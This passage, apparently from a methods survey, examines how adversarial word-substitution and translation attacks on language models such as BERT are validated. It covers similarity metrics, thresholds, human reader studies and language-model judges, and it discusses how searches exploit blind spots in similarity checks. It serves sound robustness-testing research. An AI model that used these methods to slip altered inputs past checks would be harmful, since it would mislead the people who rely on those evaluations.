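If the source's meaning has changed, the old reference is no longer valid, so Lai and colleagues drop it. They build on an earlier test that translates the changed source into the target language and back, as Sadrizadeh and colleagues did with TransFool's sentences. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, an attack replaces the Chinese for "huge" with the Chinese for "light". The model under test translates the new sentence well, but the backward translator loses the meaning, and the test wrongly counts this as the model's error.

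They therefore add a second round trip that starts from the model's output. Suppose the source is "the big house" and the model writes "la maison", leaving out "big". The first trip returns "the house". The second trip turns "la maison" into "the house" and back into "la maison", so the error evidently came from the model and not the backward translator. For English to German, Lai and colleagues count an example if the similarity after the first trip is more than 50% lower than for the original sentence and the similarity after the second is less than 50% lower.

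These examples reveal translation errors, but Lai and colleagues intend them to change the meaning, and many do. A meaning-preserving test can use the round trips as an extra check on examples that have already passed a test of the source.

### Keywords and class labels

The two-part score also works for keyword attacks if the tester redefines the similarities. The target similarity depends on whether the output contains the keyword, and s_src drops to zero whenever the changed source contains a translation of it. In that case S can't exceed 1, which rules out examples like one Henderson and colleagues criticise, where Seq2Sick got "Hund sitzt" into the German by changing the English source to mention a dog.

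For a classifier, s_tgt is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. If the label changes from correct to wrong, d_tgt is 1, so with the usual threshold any source that resembles the original at all would pass. TEAPOT's documentation uses a threshold of 1.8 instead, which requires a source chrF above 0.8. If the classifier had already mislabelled the original text, d_tgt is always 0, so the program doesn't count old errors as new ones.

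The higher threshold works poorly on short texts. "The polt is dull" has a chrF of 0.578 and fails, although it is a fair test. In a 200-word review, however, adding a single "not" leaves chrF close to 1, so the example passes even if the added word changes the correct label.

### Replacing chrF

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested dozens of metrics against human ratings. These included newer metrics that do more than count characters, such as BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, and COMET-22, a version of the learned metric COMET. Language models acting as judges were best at ranking whole translation systems. On individual segments, which matter more for TEAPOT, chrF was still among the leaders, along with BERTScore and the similar metric YiSi-1. Lavie and colleagues were surprised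 by this result and could not fully explain it.

The judges led on both tasks in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the results of that year's WMT comparison:

| Metric | Agreement on single segments | Agreement on ranking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
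| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

The organisers measured agreement on single segments differently in the two years, so some of the judges' improvement may come from the change in method. The 2026 figures still give a tester good reason to replace chrF with a judge on the target side, but little reason to replace it with COMET-22.

All these results are for ordinary translations. Lavie and colleagues report that current metrics can be fooled by fluent but irrelevant text and become unstable on very poor or unusual output, which a successful attack tends to produce. A metric also shouldn't be used to score a translation system that uses the same metric to choose among candidate translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that automatic rankings may favour such systems. The same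 risk applies to attacks, since Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, mentions later work that used TEAPOT's metrics as rewards for training an attack. An attack trained to raise S can learn to exploit pairs like "house" and "mouse".

Users can add a metric to TEAPOT by writing a short Python class. However, changing the metric on only one side removes the justification for the threshold of 1, which assumes that both sides use the same metric. Even a single metric may behave differently in two languages. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the learned metric BLEURT-20 on both sides of their attack TransFool and found an average similarity of 0.66 between the English sources and 0.49 between the French outputs. These averages count as a success under TEAPOT's rule for tests without references (0.66 + (1 − 0.49) = 1.17), but only if BLEURT-20 scores are comparable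 between English and French.

The 2026 judges in the table need no reference, so a tester can check more directly by having a judge rate the new translation twice, once against the original source and once against the changed one. "La souris est grande" would get a low rating for "The house is big" and a high one for "The mouse is big", which means that the attack changed the meaning of the source and the translator rendered the new meaning correctly. If both ratings are low, the translation is probably wrong.

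## Checking the examples with human readers

An attack's automatic checks can't determine whether the correct answer for the original text is still correct for the altered one, so a tester has to ask human readers. Studies that did this have reported results ranging from no measurable damage to a loss of meaning in nine out of ten texts. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked and which texts they showed.

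### Which questions to ask, and when

For a sentiment classifier, the check can run in four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the successful examples and shuffle it with unchanged texts from the same dataset. Leave out the originals of the sampled examples, so that nobody meets two versions of one text too early.
2. Show one text at a time and ask for its label, with "can't tell" as an option.
3. Ask whether a person wrote the text or a program altered it.
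4. Show the changed text beside its original, highlight the differences, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning.

Readers have to label the changed sentence before they see it paired with the original, because the original reveals the intended meaning. Someone who has just read "The plot is dull" knows what "The patch is dull" is supposed to mean, but without the original they may think it describes a garden.

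Dyrmishi and colleagues followed nearly this order. Each participant judged five changed and five unchanged texts one at a time, then four more changed texts, which they later saw again beside the originals. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes a similar sequence with a practice round, but puts the task of spotting altered texts last. By then readers know what the changes look like, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reader who hadn't seen them would do.

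Even when the questions are in a good order, researchers can make mistakes in coding the answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues first asked readers whether a text respected the rules of grammar, and later whether the changes introduced errors, so "yes" meant correct grammar in the early question but errors in the later one. They report with surprise that readers found more errors in texts they took to be human-written, and fewer in texts with more changes, although a grammar checker found the opposite. Texts from the attack CLARE had the most errors by the early question and the fewest by the later one. These results would all make sense if Dyrmishi and colleagues had counted "yes" answers to the early question as errors. Their conclusion that grammar has little to do with naturalness is therefore doubtful.

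Some tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, have no short list of labels. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), two people answered questions from the altered passage without seeing the correct answers, and left an answer blank if the passage no longer contained one. A third person settled disagreements. For translation, the equivalent is to ask bilingual readers whether the original reference is still a correct translation of the altered source.

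That paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two readers each accept 90% of the examples, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

### Why "similar" is the wrong word

Morris and colleagues warn that people call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. Researchers in four studies asked readers about the synonym attack TextFooler in different ways. The last column converts the studies' averages to a scale from 0 (the lowest possible answer) to 1 (the highest).

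| Study | Question | What readers saw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (film-review sentences) | Similar, ambiguous or dissimilar? | Both texts | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues (film-review sentences) | Do the changes preserve the meaning? (five options) | Both texts, differences highlighted | 0.59 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Is the meaning preserved? (four options) | Both texts | 0.49 |
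| Hauser and colleagues | Does the change preserve the meaning? (seven options) | A short fragment, changed word highlighted | 0.41 |

The comparison is rough because Jin and colleagues took their film-review examples from an attack on an LSTM, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, which may have needed more changes. But the wording and the highlighting probably account for a good part of the 0.32 gap between the two results.

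Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, argue that highlighting the changed words is essential, because workers who compare two long documents won't check the details. Their workers rated 100 single-word swaps from each of four attacks, with and without the surrounding words. PWWS's dictionary synonyms averaged 3.83 out of 7 as bare word pairs but 2.70 in context, because many matched the wrong sense of the original word.

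From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They count an attack as valid only if each of its swaps averages at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). About 24% of TextFooler's swaps pass, so an attack with two swaps has about a 6% chance of passing (0.24²), and one with three has about a 1% chance.

The estimate treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes it too high, since readers judge several changes together more harshly than one. It could also be too low, if good swaps tend to occur in the same texts. The share of valid attacks could be as high as about 24% if each text's swaps were all good or all bad, but even then most of TextFooler's examples would fail this strict test.

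Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts their original label. The two results are compatible because a text can change considerably in meaning and grammar and still keep its label. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "make for a mildly entertaining 77 minutes" to "pose for a marginally comical 77 minutes". The meaning has shifted and the grammar is odd, but the review is still faintly positive. In another, "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier switched from "negative" to "positive", as many readers would.

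### Three studies compared

The table sets the three main reader studies side by side. Figures in brackets are for unchanged texts.

| | Li and colleagues (TextBugger) | Morris and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 297 people, about three per text | Ten answers per text | 378 people |
| Changes | Mostly misspellings | Word swaps by TextFooler and the genetic attack | Word-level changes by nine attacks |
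| Texts | Film reviews and Wikipedia comments | Film and business reviews | Film and business reviews of at most 50 words |
| Original label | 94.9% (95.5%) | Not asked | 71.86% (88.78%) |
| Meaning preserved | Not asked | TextFooler 3.28 of 5, genetic attack 2.70 of 5 | 2.11 of 4 |
| Looks altered | Readers marked 30.1% of inserted errors | 57.0% (18.6%) | 60.33% (21.43%) |

The studies disagree most about labels, most likely because they change the text in different ways. A reader can recognize "awfu1" as "awful", but replacing "awful" with another word may remove the evidence for the label. Chance could explain the gap of 0.6 points that Li and colleagues found, since with roughly 1,600 answers on each side it could produce a gap of 1.5 points.

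Text length matters as well, since someone who stumbles over one sentence of a long IMDB review has many others to go by. A small 2026 study shows the effect with the attacks held constant. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label 50 examples from each of five word-swapping attacks. On single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, the volunteers gave the original label to between 62.8% and 70.4%. On IMDB reviews the figure was 86.9% to 90.6% for four of the attacks. It was only 64.4% for the fifth, an older genetic attack that changed about 20% of the words, compared with 4% to 14% for the others. Long texts are evidently safer mainly because most attacks can leave more of them alone. (The volunteers labelled no unchanged texts, and with 50 examples a rate near 70% is uncertain by about 13 points.)

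Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried to cover all sizes of change evenly, up to 40% of the words, instead of taking examples as the attacks produced them. More than three quarters of the answers about TextFooler concerned texts with over 20% of the words changed, while Morris and colleagues measured an average of 18.9% for that attack on Rotten Tomatoes. Larger changes made readers more suspicious and the meaning less clear, but had no detectable effect on the labels, so the sampling doesn't explain the low figure of 71.86%.

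The choice of attacks does more to explain it:

| Attack | Original label | Judged altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
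| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

BAE and CLARE, which take their words from a masked language model, produced some of the least suspicious texts, yet readers labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. Choosing attacks only by how natural their examples looked would therefore have selected two of the worst for a fair test. The bottom four attacks in the table don't differ reliably from unchanged texts or from one another. IGA's figure is based on 88 answers, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. FGA (a faster version of the genetic attack) and IGA change at most 20% of the words, which improves their results in the columns on suspicion and meaning.

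### What readers notice

Readers in two of the studies were almost equally accurate at telling altered text from real text, although this is not obvious from the published figures. Morris and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. This is the average of two rates: judges identified 57.0% of altered sentences as altered and 81.4% of real sentences as real. Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures, averaged the same way, give 69.4%. A tester should report both rates, because a reader who judges every text altered will catch all the altered ones.

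Li and colleagues' 30.1% measures something else. It is the share of inserted errors that readers marked, not the share of texts in which they noticed something. TextBugger changed about ten words in a typical film review. If readers spot each change with a probability of 0.301, independently of the rest, the chance that they spot at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.301)¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Readers could therefore find only a small share of the errors and still see signs of tampering in nearly every text. Li and colleagues conclude that the changes are inconspicuous, which has some support, since readers marked 38.0% of the errors that were already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest changes to find and word swaps the hardest. Readers often caught a zero in place of an "o" but seldom a "1" in place of an "l".

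Readers suspect that a text has been altered mostly because it is hard to understand. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers thought a program had altered 86.8% of the changed texts whose meaning they called "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they called "very clear".

### Studies of newer attacks

Results from 2025 reader studies also vary. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report the worst result in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their attack, which replaces or deletes words, fooled the classifiers more than 99% of the time and scored well on automatic measures of similarity. But when assessors in a shared task checked a sample of its texts by hand, they found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to replacements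 from a masked language model, as with BAE, and much of the nonsense to deleted words. The assessors looked only at a fact-checking dataset, where altering one name can change the claim, so the same attack might do less harm to a film review.

Attacks that write fluent new text do better in tests with human readers. In *Q-FAKER*, four readers correctly labelled 84% of the original texts and 82% of the changed ones on one task, and 97% and 94% on another. They rated the changed texts slightly more natural than the originals. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people were given a summary of the events and rated how realistic original and rewritten statements were. The study found no difference between the two, but these ratings would not reveal a changed detail that the summary left out. Readers can also miss plain synonym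 swaps in some settings. Lin and colleagues found this with scientific papers, even when they had told readers to expect alterations.

### Readers make mistakes too

Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 28% of the changed texts and about 11% of the unchanged ones. The attacks can't be responsible for all of the disagreement on the changed texts, because some reviews are ambiguous, some readers were careless, and some of the dataset's labels may be wrong. Simply subtracting the two rates attributes 17 percentage points to the attacks.

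A slightly more careful estimate depends on what the changes did. Let v be the share of changed texts that really kept their label, and suppose that readers label those correctly 88.78% of the time, as they do unchanged texts. If every other change reversed the sentiment, readers would give the original label to those texts only by mistake, 11.22% of the time:

0.7186 = 0.8878 · v + 0.1122 · (1 − v), so v ≈ 0.78

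But if the other changes turned the text into nonsense, readers would have to guess, and half of them would hit the original label by luck:

0.7186 = 0.8878 · v + 0.5 · (1 − v), so v ≈ 0.56

The share of spoiled texts is then between 22% and 44%. Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only "positive" and "negative" as answers, so their results can't be used to distinguish the two cases. This is why the label question includes "can't tell".

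### Correcting the success rate

Once readers have judged a random sample of the successes, the correction is one multiplication. Suppose an attack changes the model's answer on 80% of the inputs. The tester draws 200 of these successes, and readers confirm the original label on 144 of them, or 72%. The rate of valid successes is

0.80 × 0.72 = 0.576, or about 58%

The audit of 200 texts brings its own uncertainty. The 95% margin on the 72% is 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200) ≈ 6.2 points, and multiplying by 0.80 gives 5 points. The tester can report 58%, plus or minus 5. (The 80% is an estimate as well, but if it comes from 1,000 inputs it adds only a fraction of a point to the margin.)

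The report should also give the result for the unchanged texts. If readers confirmed only 90% of those, they probably rejected some valid adversarial examples too. Dividing 72% by 90% would raise the valid share to 80% and the corrected rate to 64%, assuming readers never accepted an invalid example.

Even a well-corrected rate doesn't measure how many inputs have a valid adversarial example. Most attacks stop at the first text that changes the model's answer. If readers reject that text, a longer search might have found a valid one for the same input. A low corrected rate can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack used unsuitable words.

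### How many readers and how many texts

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. If readers judge 72% of the examples valid, the margin is 8.8 percentage points with 100 texts, 6.2 with 200 and 3.1 with 800. Researchers who can collect only a fixed number of answers must still choose between using more texts and having more readers judge each one.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, the better of two binary classifiers is easier to identify from single labels on many texts than from majority votes on fewer texts, because voting improves the labels too little to make up for the smaller sample. An audit instead estimates a rate, which readers' mistakes can push up or down. If readers are each right 89% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of three is right about 97% of the time. But Li and colleagues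 found that almost all the wrong labels fell on a few ambiguous texts, where extra readers help little.

With 600 answers, a tester who needs only the rate of valid examples can show 600 texts to one reader each and use the unchanged texts to correct for readers' mistakes. A tester who also wants to keep the valid examples, for instance as training data, has to identify them, which calls for three readers on each of 200 texts.

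Questions with graded answers need more readers. Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each pair on a five-point scale, and on average only about five of them chose the most popular answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated how best to divide a budget of answers between items and readers when comparing two models on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity. On every dataset, 1,000 answers or fewer were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten readers per item. Morris and colleagues also collected 1,000 answers for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten answers on each of 100 texts. Based on the simulations, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends adding items if only the majority's answer matters and adding readers if the spread of opinion matters.

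A thousand answers from ten people are less informative than a thousand from 300, because each person has habits that carry over from text to text. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Li and colleagues took the simple precaution of limiting each worker to 20 reviews.

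The readers can include non-native speakers. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people with limited English gave changed texts the original label 72.4% of the time, compared with 70.7% for native speakers. Suspicion rates varied more, from 54.8% among people with limited English to 64.6% among those with professional English. A study of naturalness should therefore recruit readers similar to the texts' intended audience.

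## Setting automatic similarity thresholds

People can't judge every candidate text during a search, so attacks rely on automatic checks. Most of these checks score each candidate, and the attack accepts only those that reach a threshold. A threshold that is too low lets through texts whose meaning has changed, while one that is too high rejects texts that keep the original meaning.

### Five kinds of check

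The simplest check compares a word with its replacement by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose "dull" has the embedding (3, 4) and "boring" has (4, 3), though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Both vectors have a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so their cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine similarity between "dull" and "slow", at (5, 0), is 15/25 = 0.60, and between "dull" and "lively", at (4, −3), it is 0. A threshold of 0.5 would allow both "boring" and "slow" as replacements for "dull", while a threshold of 0.9 would allow only "boring".

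A sentence encoder gives each text a single vector, and the same formula compares the two vectors. Papers don't all report the same quantity. TextFooler's official minimum of 0.841 is an angular similarity (1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the vectors), which Hauser and colleagues convert to a cosine of 0.878.

A grammar checker such as LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, counts the errors in both texts, and the attack rejects any change that adds one. An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another. It must predict implication in both directions, because "The train leaves Paris at nine" implies "The train leaves Paris" but not the reverse. The tester can also ask a language-model judge, in ordinary words, about the exact property the test needs, such as whether the old reference translation is still correct.

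### How a long text hides a reversed word

Suppose a sentence encoder averaged word vectors that all had length 1 and were at right angles to one another. Replacing one of n words with a word whose vector pointed in the opposite direction would then give a cosine similarity of (n − 2)/n between the original and altered texts. That is 0.80 for a ten-word sentence, 0.90 for 20 words and 0.99 for a 200-word review. At a threshold of 0.98, one such replacement would pass in any text of 100 words or more.

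Real encoders do more than average, but they can make the same mistake. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* uses the term "second-order" for examples that fool the check, whatever the tested model does. In one case, an entailment model correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When the first of these sentences becomes "Two women are standing down", the model correctly switches to "contradiction". But the encoder gives the original and changed sentences a cosine of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.8 would count the switch as the model's error. In a film review, changing "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old" still left the cosine at 0.92.

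Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how different kinds of word replacement affect sentence similarity scores. In short news items, they replaced one to ten words at positions that TextFooler had changed, using one kind of replacement at a time. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, antonyms lowered the cosine similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Two stronger encoders did no better. Two others, trained on people's similarity ratings, were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but at least one of them still had trouble distinguishing synonyms that fit the word's sense in context from synonyms for its other senses.

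One remedy is to compare only a 15-word window around each change, so that a swap counts equally in a short text and a long one. Chiang and Lee found that comparing whole texts gave higher cosine similarities than comparing these windows. A window misses changes elsewhere in the text, so a tester who uses one should also limit the total number of changes.

The check should also compare each candidate with the original rather than the previous version. When Hauser and colleagues made this change to TextFooler without changing its thresholds, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

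### Why a search finds a check's blind spots

A check can be accurate on most candidates and still be wrong about nearly all the ones an attack keeps. Suppose an attack proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are fair and 900 change the correct label. The check accepts 90 of the fair texts and only 45 of the others, so two thirds of what it accepts is fair. Now suppose the classifier errs on 2% of the fair texts and rightly changes its label on 80% of the others. The number of recorded successes is

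90 × 0.02 + 45 × 0.80 = 1.8 + 36 = 37.8

About 95% of these "successes" are errors in the similarity check. With a better classifier, the share is even higher because there are fewer real classifier errors for the search to find.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) measured a milder version of this effect. Its search altered texts until a particular synonym swap changed the model's answer. Readers then labelled the sentiment of both the original and the altered texts, before and after that swap. The two labels matched for 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the altered ones.

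Raising the threshold on word similarity tends to remove synonyms before it removes other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". Chiang and Lee measured how well such a threshold separates synonyms for the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, 0.627 against synonyms for the wrong sense, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. The last score is below chance because different forms of a word tend to be closer together than real synonyms are.

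The grammar checker LanguageTool misses most of the wrong word forms. In 1,039 news items with no detected errors, Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to forms that made the text ungrammatical. LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors per item. It missed "IBM to hires even more new workers", for example. In the reader study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the changed texts, while readers reported new errors in 40.6%. Readers can be wrong about grammar too, but the 17.7% may include errors that were there before the attack.

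### TextFooler with stricter limits

Morris and colleagues used readers' ratings to choose new thresholds for TextFooler. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the average answer at each level of cosine similarity, they raised the minimum for word pairs from 0.5 to 0.9.

With that limit in place, they generated texts at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Readers rated 100 texts from each threshold on the same five-point scale as in the study of the original attack. At 0.98 the average answer was "agree" (4), so the researchers chose that value. They also added a LanguageTool check to reject any text with new errors. The search method stayed the same.

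The threshold of 0.98 applies to a BERT encoder trained to rate similarity. Chiang and Lee describe the strict attack as using the Universal Sentence Encoder instead. Anyone rerunning the attack should check which encoder the program loads, because the same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders.

The table compares the original attack with the strict one on BERT models. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs for testing entailment models.

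| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Texts with new grammar errors, original | Success rate, original | Success rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 28.3% | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 61.2% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 26.7% | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 20.1% | 95.1% | 14.8% |

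The ratings improved on all three review datasets, although Yelp's average stayed just below the target of 4. On Rotten Tomatoes, readers' accuracy at telling altered sentences from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The strict attack discards every text in which LanguageTool finds a new grammar error, so its remaining texts have none by LanguageTool's count.

Some of the remaining successes look like real errors by BERT. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" switched the prediction from negative to positive.

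Morris and colleagues then removed one check at a time and measured the success rate again.

| Dataset | All three checks | No sentence limit | No word limit | No grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% | 11.6% |
| IMDB | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| SNLI | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 14.3% | 44.4% | 82.7% | 15.4% |

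(The paper gives the MNLI rate with all three checks as 14.8% in one place and 14.3% in another.)

The word limit blocked the most attacks on every dataset. Without it, the attack succeeded more often on IMDB than the original TextFooler, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98. This is consistent with the idea that a sentence encoder does little to restrain changes in long reviews. But length can't fully explain the result, because success rates were also high on the short entailment sentences, where one word may decide the answer.

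These tests measure how many attacks each check blocks, but not whether it blocks the right ones, since a check that rejected texts at random could also lower the success rate. Finding that out would require readers to rate the extra texts that get through when each check is removed.

The grammar checker changed the result by only 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the strict attack exploited the checker's weakness with verbs. On AG News, Chiang and Lee found that 43.2% of the strict attack's replacements were other forms of the same word, compared with 4.99% of the original attack's. In one news item, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". Readers can still understand the text, so it may be a fair test of a topic classifier, but it fails the grammar requirement that the strict attack was meant to enforce.

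### A robust model or an overly strict filter

The fall from 86.6% to 10.6% could mean that BERT makes few errors as long as a text keeps its meaning. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time when the changes preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues agree, and they got similarly low success rates with looser limits, so the low rates don't depend on the extreme values of 0.9 and 0.98. With a minimum word similarity of 0.8 and a sentence similarity of 0.90, measured against the original, TextFooler succeeded 7.51% of the time on AG News and 11.09% on Yelp.

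*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) suggests that a classifier's errors can be rare under ordinary variation in wording even when attacks find them easily. For each text, the paper considers the region of all texts that a set of allowed word swaps can produce. On IMDB, attacks found a text that fooled BERT in 89.9% of regions, yet in 90.66% of regions BERT resisted random swaps with a probability above 0.9. How well either figure measures robustness depends on whether the allowed swaps preserve meaning.

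Strict limits could also lower the success rate by discarding fair tests. Hauser and colleagues note that readers accepted some changes that score below 0.90 and 0.98. For example, the original TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which the strict version did not. This change hardly affects the sentiment, so a sentiment test could arguably use it. The original also changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", but that turns praise into criticism, so the strict version was right to exclude it.

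How strict the threshold should be depends largely on what has to stay the same. If TextFooler's texts on Rotten Tomatoes kept their sentiment label as often as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues (85.9%), about 74% of attacks (0.866 × 0.859) would yield a usable text, roughly seven times the strict rate. The estimate is rough, because that study attacked a different model and readers sometimes give a garbled text its original label by luck. Still, it suggests that the strict limits suit tests in which the full meaning must survive, but discard too many texts when only the label has to.

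To settle the question, a tester could take a random sample of the texts that fooled the model under the loose limits but fail the strict ones, and have readers judge them. Let r be the share that readers accept. On Rotten Tomatoes, the rate of fair successes would then be about

10.6% + 76.0% × r

This assumes that all the strict successes are fair and that the loose attack succeeds wherever the strict one does. If r is 5%, the total is 14.4%, and BERT was far more robust than reported. If r is 50%, the total is 48.6%, and the strict attack missed most of BERT's errors. The published average rating of 3.37 doesn't determine r, because a mix of 5s and 1s could give the same average as a mix of 3s and 4s.

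Even a low r would leave some doubt, because the attack stops at its first success. The tester would need to keep searching after each rejection.

### Language models as judges of meaning

A language-model judge can do some of the readers' work. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) compared language models' ratings of fluency and meaning with people's ratings on news titles altered by synonym attacks. It also raised the concern, which still applies, that adversarial texts are unusual, so a judge's training data may contain few like them.

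*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service, released in October 2026, that applies 68 kinds of small change to a text, from typos to paraphrases. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning, three times per pair. It found the same meaning in all the pairs with changed formatting and in 74% of those with word-level changes such as typos and synonyms. The average was 67% across all the changes meant to preserve meaning and 15% for a control group of changes that alter the content, so the judge could tell the two groups apart.

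The judge gave low marks to changes in individual characters, such as swapping letters for similar-looking ones, although Tran says a reader would recover the meaning. Tran treats those marks as a sign that the judge is discriminating. But if readers do understand the texts, the judge is wrongly rejecting them, and a test of typing errors that used this judge would lose many valid examples. The study can't settle this because it had no human readers, and it used only six original texts.

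Asking the judge a more specific question may help. It could correct the spelling before comparing the texts, or label the changed text without seeing the original, as two language models did in the October 2026 tests of decision models.

The same study found a rank correlation of 0.57 between the judge's verdicts and sentence-encoder cosine. The two measures can still disagree on many pairs at that level of correlation, although Tran calls the cosine redundant because of it. The pairs on which they disagree are good ones to show to readers first.

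In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) had six language models rewrite 16,000 human-written texts to test detectors of machine-generated text, then checked a sample of 2,000 pairs. Across the 36 rewriting methods, BERTScore ranged from 0.751 to 0.982 and GPT-4o's ratings from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three annotators also read 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71.

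That combination is better than any one score, but being faithful to the topic is a weaker standard than having the same meaning. A rewritten film review can stay on topic and reverse the original's verdict. The weaker standard does less harm in this study because the correct label, "machine-written", doesn't depend on what the text says. The study can't supply a threshold for other tests, because it doesn't report how the annotators' judgments varied with the automatic scores. BERTScore is also a doubtful choice for setting one. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* found it worse than the Universal Sentence Encoder at accepting synonym swaps while rejecting antonym swaps, in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

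The search will find examples that a judge inside the loop gets wrong, as it would with any other check. A tester can reduce this risk by using one judge during the search and a different one for the final count, and by having readers audit a sample of the results.

### Choosing a threshold on one sample and testing it on another

The following procedure works for a cosine, a judge's rating or any other score.

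1. Run the attack with loose limits and draw a random sample of the texts that fooled the model. A sample of ordinary paraphrases would miss the texts that exploit the check.
2. Have readers decide whether each text is fair by the standard the test needs, such as the same label or the same full meaning.
3. Split the sample at random into two halves, keeping all versions of one original in the same half.
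4. Set a target in advance, for instance that at most 10% of the accepted texts may be unfair.
5. Find the lowest threshold that meets the target on the first half.
6. Apply that threshold once to the second half, and report the result even if it misses the target.

In the invented results below, each half has 200 texts. A false accept is an unfair text that passes, and a false reject is a fair text that fails.

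| Sample | Threshold | False accepts | False rejects | Unfair share of accepted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half (80 fair, 120 unfair) | 0.80 | 70 | 4 | 48% |
| First half | 0.90 | 24 | 14 | 27% |
| First half | 0.95 | 6 | 26 | 10% |
| First half | 0.98 | 1 | 56 | 4% |
| Second half (78 fair, 122 unfair) | 0.95 | 9 | 27 | 15% |

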